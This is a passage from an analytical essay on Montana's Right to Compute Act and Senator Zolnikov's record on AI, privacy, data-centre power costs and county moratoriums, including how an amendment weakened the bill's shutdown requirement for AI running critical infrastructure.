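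Zolnikov didn't answer the objection in the Pluribus News article. The closest reply from his side is Cobb's remark there, "We already have laws against doing bad things." Barkley likewise argues that many AI bills duplicate existing law. Both are reasons to think new rules are unnecessary, but they don't show that voters agree.

A better reply is that the polls are vague. A voter who wants rules for AI may be thinking of deepfakes, which Zolnikov also wants to restrict, and voters' support for a federal agency is little evidence of what they think about state laws. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored Texas's AI law, told Bloomberg Government that some states regulate what AI "could theoretically do", while Texas picked out things it definitely didn't want AI to do, such as making sexual material involving children. Zolnikov also prefers narrow rules. But Carson says that voters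 also want protection against criminals and terrorists using AI, and lawmakers who wait for proof of that danger may act too late.

### Federal pre-emption

If differing state AI laws are bad for business, Congress could override them all, which lawyers call pre-emption. Some of Zolnikov's allies want this. Lee and Castro think a federal moratorium on state AI laws is necessary even where states pass a right to compute. According to Western MT News, a group of Mountain West business leaders also backed a moratorium and complained that competitors in China and the European Union have a single set of rules. Their complaint is more about inconsistency than strictness, since the EU's rules are stricter than those of nearly any US state.

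In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Zolnikov called the situation "kind of a Catch-22", according to AI News' *Big Beautiful Bill Would Block State AI Regulation for 10 Years*, an article written with help from ChatGPT that doesn't give the original source of the quotation. He said that "they", presumably Congress, didn't want the states to regulate AI, refused to do it themselves and were now considering a ban. "What do you do?" he asked. He was expressing frustration rather than taking a position on the moratorium, and he doesn't seem to have taken a clearer one elsewhere.

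Other Montana Republicans did oppose the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Representative Braxton Mitchell, whose own bill limits how state agencies use AI, told AI News that he hoped Congress would drop it. Senator Barry Usher joined a press conference against it, as Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reported. A Senate Commerce Committee document lists Montana's governor among 17 Republican governors who wrote to the Senate about the harm it would do. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

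Zolnikov's hesitation is understandable. He told American Thinker that the benefit of state lawmaking is "50 experiments, the lab of democracy", and the drawback is that many of them are hostile to new technology. A moratorium would have stopped Colorado's experiment, but it could also have blocked Montana's laws on deepfakes and on government use of AI. The Right to Compute Act would probably have survived, because it mainly restricts governments.

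The dispute remains unsettled. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* points out that an executive order can't pre-empt state law by itself. In March 2026 more than 50 Republican state legislators protested White House pressure on Utah. In June, 203 legislators opposed a draft federal bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

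### Other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council's model bill makes Montana's Act easy to copy, but on State Policy Network's 2026 list, Montana was still the only state that had enacted a law. The New Hampshire House killed Ammon's constitutional amendment. He then introduced an ordinary bill, HB 1124, which uses Montana's test, and had an AI tool testify in favor of it at the hearing. State Policy Network's list also includes bills that were introduced but not passed in Ohio and South Carolina. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that South Dakota is also considering a bill and that a similar measure in Idaho died in committee. Arizona enacted a narrower law in 2025, which stops local governments from restricting computing at a person's home.

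Bills modeled on the Act may be weaker than the original. Barkley supported Ohio's bill in the Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), but he warned that the bill's loose definition of a compelling interest could let regulators justify almost anything "in the name of safety or convenience". He asked Ohio to use Montana's definition.

Even faithful copies might have little effect on the laws Zolnikov complains about. Republican legislators sponsored most of these bills, and Bloomberg Government found in March 2026 that Republican-led states were mostly failing to pass AI laws anyway, with exceptions such as Texas. California, Colorado and New York are unlikely to adopt a right to compute.

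## The limits Zolnikov accepts

Zolnikov accepts some rules for AI. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he told the Daily Montanan. He doesn't seem to have said how narrow a rule must be, or whether lawmakers must wait for someone to get hurt before they write one. His meaning is clearer from the bills he has sponsored and signed on to, though not all of them follow this approach.

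Zolnikov also complained that some of the 2025 technology bills contained good ideas but were "not always well written", as Hansen (2025) reported in *Lawmakers consider state energy capacity with AI, data centers looming*. He wanted future bills to go through a specialist committee first.

### Deepfakes, fraud and health insurance

The Act's definition of a compelling government interest gives four examples. A government may act against "conduct that deceives or defrauds the public". It may protect people, especially minors, from anyone who distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content knowing what it is. The other two examples concern risk policies for AI in critical infrastructure and nuisances from data centres.

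A listed interest helps a government in court but isn't enough to win the case, because the rule must still be narrowly tailored. A city could probably fine people for knowingly sharing fake nude pictures of their neighbours, but it probably couldn't ban image generators altogether for the same reason, since most people use them for harmless things. The list's deepfake example covers only people who distribute the material, so a city that wanted to stop a company from selling an app that undresses people in photographs would have to argue that the list is open-ended.

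In 2025 Zolnikov co-sponsored three bills by Jill Cohenour that show what limits he accepts in practice. House Bill 513 dealt with sexually explicit images, both real and AI-made. A first offence would bring a $500 fine, six months in jail or both, according to the Daily Montanan, and a repeat offence would be a felony. The bill is about as narrow as a rule on AI can be, because it punishes a particular act and does not restrict the software.

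House Bill 514 gave all Montanans a legal right over the use of their name, image and likeness. Lawyers often treat this kind of right as intellectual property, and the Act leaves intellectual property law untouched, so the two shouldn't conflict.

House Bill 556, on AI in health insurance, is a harder case. Cohenour said algorithms "should not be determining what kind of healthcare somebody gets", and her bill would also have let regulators inspect insurers' AI software. BlueCross BlueShield of Montana called the bill vague and said the company used automation only to approve treatment, never to deny it. None of the Act's four examples covers this bill. An insurer could argue that requiring a doctor to review every denial would protect patients without software inspections.

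Colorado's AI Act also covers decisions about medical care, so Zolnikov apparently doesn't object to regulating such decisions as long as the law is limited to one industry. But co-sponsoring a bill takes only a signature, and he may not have agreed with every clause. Pluribus News reported that lawmakers passed bills on intimate deepfakes and on likeness that year, but its roundup doesn't mention the insurance bill.

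### AI that runs a dam

As first introduced in the Montana Legislature, Zolnikov's bill was much stricter about critical infrastructure than the law Gianforte signed. If AI software opened and closed a dam's gates, for example, the operator would have had to be able to switch off the AI's control and return it to people within a reasonable time. The operator would also have needed a plan for running the dam without the AI, and would have had to review and test its risk policy every year.

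Zolnikov requested an amendment, found in the Montana Legislature's records, that replaced all of this. The operator now has to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised set of guidelines, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan written under federal requirements is enough. The Act sets no deadline and doesn't require the operator to test the policy. Read literally, it doesn't require the operator to follow the policy either.

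The NIST guidelines make up for some of the loss. They recommend having a way to deactivate an AI system that misbehaves, so a careful operator would probably arrange one. But the operator only has to consider that advice. There may also be no policy yet in the first weeks, when an off switch is most useful because the operator knows least about how the software behaves.

The amendment further limited the duty to "critical artificial intelligence", meaning AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The enacted text does not define "consequential decision". Opening a dam's gates is surely consequential in ordinary English, but the phrase is also a technical term in laws about automated discrimination. Colorado's AI Act uses it for decisions such as hiring, and Montana's list of exempt technologies, from spell-checkers to spreadsheets, closely resembles Colorado's.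 If a Montana judge gave the phrase its Colorado meaning, the duty would cover hardly any software in a dam or a refinery.

The drafters seem to have borrowed language from the kind of law Zolnikov's allies object to and left out the definition that explained it. The mistake is embarrassing for a senator who complains about badly written technology bills.

The exemptions leave another gap. They cover chatbots that make recommendations, provided an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content, so an operator who opens the gates whenever a chatbot advises it may have no duty.

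Zolnikov doesn't appear to have explained the amendment publicly, and no reasons are given in its text. The allowance for federal plans suggests he wanted to spare utilities from doing the same paperwork twice. That would be a sensible reason to simplify the duty, but it doesn't explain why the policy isn't required until the AI is already running. The shutdown requirement also fitted his rule well, since it was specific and applied only to a short list of dangerous sites.

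The amendment may make it harder for anyone else to require an off switch. The first version listed the ability to shut down such AI as a compelling interest, whereas the Act lists only the risk policy. A state agency could still make a good case that preventing a flood is an interest of the highest order. But the dam's owner could reply that lawmakers considered a shutdown requirement and chose something less restrictive.

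Other sources besides Western MT News also reported that the shutdown requirement survived. LegiScan's summary of the passed bill and the bill's title in the Montana Free Press tracker both still include the phrase "requiring shutdowns". In an online thread, *Montana passes Right to Compute act*, a commenter quoted a description that included the shutdown mechanism, then attacked the law, arguing that its mandatory safety measures would favour large companies.

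### Health, safety and fees

The Senate also gave governments more room to restrict computation. The first version of the bill allowed restrictions only for a compelling interest "in public health or safety", and the enacted text dropped those words. A county that wants to protect people's savings or privacy therefore doesn't have to present this as a safety measure. The original limit didn't suit the bill's own example of fraud, which usually costs people money rather than harming their health.

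The Senate also removed "fee" from the list of government actions that must pass the test. This may have limited effect, because the list still includes ordinances and conditions, and cities usually charge fees through one or the other. But a city's lawyer could cite the deletion as a sign that lawmakers didn't want every charge on a data centre to face strict scrutiny.

Overall, the bill became slightly weaker as a protection against government, and much weaker as a safety rule for companies that use AI.

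### Personal data

Zolnikov's privacy laws restrict what companies may do with their computers. The 2023 consumer law lets Montanans opt out of the sale of their data. A bill he carried in 2025 extended it to companies with data on at least 25,000 Montanans, down from 50,000, according to Pluribus News. The bill also allowed fines of up to $7,500 per violation and ended companies' 60-day grace period for fixing problems. His neural data bill requires "express consent" before a company collects, uses or discloses data about someone's brain activity.

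The neural data bill sets limits in advance instead of allowing the technology first. Zolnikov expected advertisers to want this data once products like Neuralink's brain implants reached the market, and he wanted to "set some lines in the sand" before then, Murphy reported. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that if lawmakers can see how a technology could do harm or good, they should "redirect it so that it's beneficial".

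Supporters of AI safety laws say much the same about AI. Zolnikov may think that the misuse of brain data is easier to foresee, or that asking for consent costs a company less than a safety test. Both distinctions are reasonable, but he hasn't drawn either in his published remarks. Without them, it is hard to see why early rules for AI would be a sign of fear if early rules for brain data are wise.

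Applying the Act's test to Zolnikov's privacy laws is a fair check on his consistency, though they don't legally need to pass it. A company that analyses brain data is using computers for a purpose that would otherwise be lawful. Privacy isn't among the Act's four examples of a compelling interest, but Article II, section 10 of the Montana constitution explicitly protects individual privacy, so a judge would readily accept it as one. The company would argue that letting people opt out would be less restrictive than making it ask everyone first. Montana could answer that most people won't realise what a headband can record about them. The neural data law would probably pass, and so might the consumer law, which relies more on opting out.

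Another Zolnikov bill would have more trouble under the Act, which should make it difficult to ban particular software. The bill barred medical and research facilities from using genetic sequencing software from hostile nations such as China, and required them to store Montanans' sequencing data in the United States. Pluribus News reported that it passed the legislature, but it may have been vetoed, since Hansen later listed a genomics bill among several vetoed measures the interim committee hoped to revive. Keeping genetic data from a foreign government is a serious purpose, but a laboratory could offer to protect the data by running the software on machines with no internet connection.

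Zolnikov's remark that people own their thoughts suggests a way to reconcile privacy with the right to compute. If people own their data, a company that uses it without permission is like someone who borrows a neighbour's tractor without asking, and a right to use one's own tools doesn't cover that. The idea works well for brain data, because nobody else has much of a claim to what goes on in a person's head.

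The idea that people own their data works less well for ordinary consumer data. When someone buys a pair of boots, the shop also has a record of the sale, and it isn't obvious that the customer owns the shop's copy. If people owned every fact about themselves, a politician could stop a newspaper from keeping a database of his votes.

The consumer law doesn't treat data as property either. It doesn't cover a company with data on only 10,000 Montanans, whereas theft is illegal however few the victims. The threshold makes more sense as consumer protection that spares small businesses, which fits Zolnikov's dislike of big tech. Consumer protection is a good enough reason for a privacy law, but it means that he accepts restrictions on computing to protect people who don't own the computer, as supporters of many AI laws do.

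### Who pays for the electricity

Zolnikov's main concern about data centres is money. He told KMPT that a data centre might want power for only five years when the plant that supplies it takes 15 years to pay off. Suppose the plant costs $300 million and, ignoring interest, customers repay it in equal yearly amounts. If the data centre leaves after five years, $200 million is still owed, and the utility may try to collect it from its other customers. Zolnikov said that "putting the risk on the back of grandma is an unacceptable standard". He suggested that either the utility build the plant through a subsidiary, so that the utility and the data centre carry the risk, or data centres build their own power supply.

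His interim committee drafted a bill to address the problem. Szpaller (2026), in *Lawmakers don't want ratepayers saddled with data center costs*, reported that the committee's Republicans and Democrats voted unanimously on 9 September to advance the draft for the 2027 session. Under the draft, the Public Service Commission would put new customers that need at least 5 megawatts in a separate class. It would have to prevent their costs from shifting to other customers and demand financial guarantees in case they shut down. The draft doesn't deal with data centres that generate their own power.

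NorthWestern Energy, the state's largest utility, said it didn't oppose the protections but called it unrealistic to prevent every cost shift. "Every time a customer comes on or off the system, there's harm to someone," its lawyer Mike Green told the committee. Zolnikov admitted that the draft leans towards consumers and needs more work. But the risk is real. Senator Gayle Lammers described a cryptocurrency mine in his town, Hardin, that is now mostly vacant, while the local power station has laid off all its workers.

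Hardly anyone in Montana openly disagrees with the principle. Morris (2026), in *Montana Data Center Electricity*, a presentation on the Montana Chamber of Commerce's website, argues that state law already protects existing customers from harm when large new ones arrive. In March 2026 NorthWestern Energy proposed its own terms for large customers, which its *Data centers and Montana's energy future* presents as a way to protect existing ones. The Montana Governor's Office announced in *Gov. Gianforte, DEQ Intervene in Large New Load Tariff Case* (2026) that the state would join the proceedings so that large users "pay their own way".

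The main dispute is over who sets the terms. Anne Hedges of the Montana Environmental Information Center, an environmental group, wants the commission to set them, and told lawmakers that NorthWestern's proposal leaves too many decisions to NorthWestern. She also complains that data centres have paid a property tax rate of just 0.9% since 2017, and that the legislature extended the rate to related power plants and transmission lines in 2025. The draft legislation would protect household electricity bills but wouldn't change the tax rate.

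The draft fits Zolnikov's principles better than his privacy laws do. It sorts customers by how much electricity they need, regardless of what their computers are doing. It is also compatible with the ban on unduly discriminatory rates in the 2023 cryptocurrency mining law. Montana Code Annotated compares miners' rates with those of similar industrial users only "after accounting for the cost of service", so the commission could still charge miners for the costs they cause.

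### Whether a moratorium would survive

Many Montanans want to stop data centres altogether, at least for a while. The projects are enormous by local standards. *Data Centers 101*, a presentation by the legislative analyst Mohr, puts the power needs of Quantica's Broadview project at 1,000 megawatts. Drew reported that Missoula County's planning director, Karen Hughes, said backup power for a 37-megawatt data centre would match the needs of all Missoula's households combined. Quantica's project would need 27 times as much power as that data centre.

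In July 2026 Missoula County banned the construction and expansion of data centres for one year while it wrote new rules. The company Krambu had wanted to build one at an old mill in Bonner, but the site's owner withdrew his support the same week. The moratorium is a good test of how much the Act's nuisance example allows.

A common law nuisance is an unreasonable interference with people's use of their land or with a right of the public. Constant noise, fumes and polluted water can qualify, but a higher electricity bill almost certainly doesn't. The Act lets governments "prevent" nuisances as well as stop them, so a county can act before a nuisance begins. Missoula County's resolution mentions noise, vibration, heat and air quality, which all fit the definition. But Hughes said the crux of the emergency was energy and water consumption, which are the hardest to call nuisances. The county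 would have to persuade a judge that these are compelling interests in their own right.

The county would also have to explain why it needed a complete ban. Its best argument is that developers could otherwise rush in applications under the old rules before the new ones were ready. The US Supreme Court was sympathetic to this reasoning in 2002, when it ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. But the county would face a harder test under the Act. A developer would ask why the county hadn't paused only the largest projects, or approved small ones that met limits on noise and water.

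On the broad reading of the Act, the moratorium would be hard to defend, although a pause limited to very large data centres might survive. The county would have a better chance on the narrow reading, because a developer would struggle to show that ordinary zoning infringes its rights.

The county also has less need for a pause as it learns more. *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations* (Fairbanks, 2026) reported on 13 November that the commissioners had unanimously accepted a study of data centres' impacts and told staff to draft new zoning rules. The study should help them defend those rules, since the Act requires evidence. But once the rules are ready, the county can no longer say it needs time to work out what to do.

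Other counties are not as far along as Missoula. Thompson (2026) reports in *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers* that commissioners there voted to pursue a temporary moratorium in September. The Broadview petition in Yellowstone County went much further than a pause, because it would have required two-thirds of registered voters to approve a data centre. At 60% turnout, a data centre would lose even if everyone who voted supported it. The rule would almost certainly fail the Act's test, since voters could block a quiet, self-powered data centre without giving any reason.

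Opponents there have since turned to a new initiative that would make the county disclose its communications with the data centre industry, Tollefson (2026) reported in October in *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*. The county has gone to court because it doubts that the wording is legal. The Act shouldn't be much of an obstacle to this initiative, since disclosing officials' communications doesn't restrict anyone's use of a computer.

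Zolnikov doesn't appear to have said whether counties should be able to pause construction. A moratorium blocks projects before they start, so his rule weighs against one, even though he shares some of the worries behind it. The legislature may decide the question when it meets in January 2027. Mohr's presentation lists moratoriums among the possible topics, and Missoula County commissioner Josh Slotnick has warned his constituents that lawmakers have "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".
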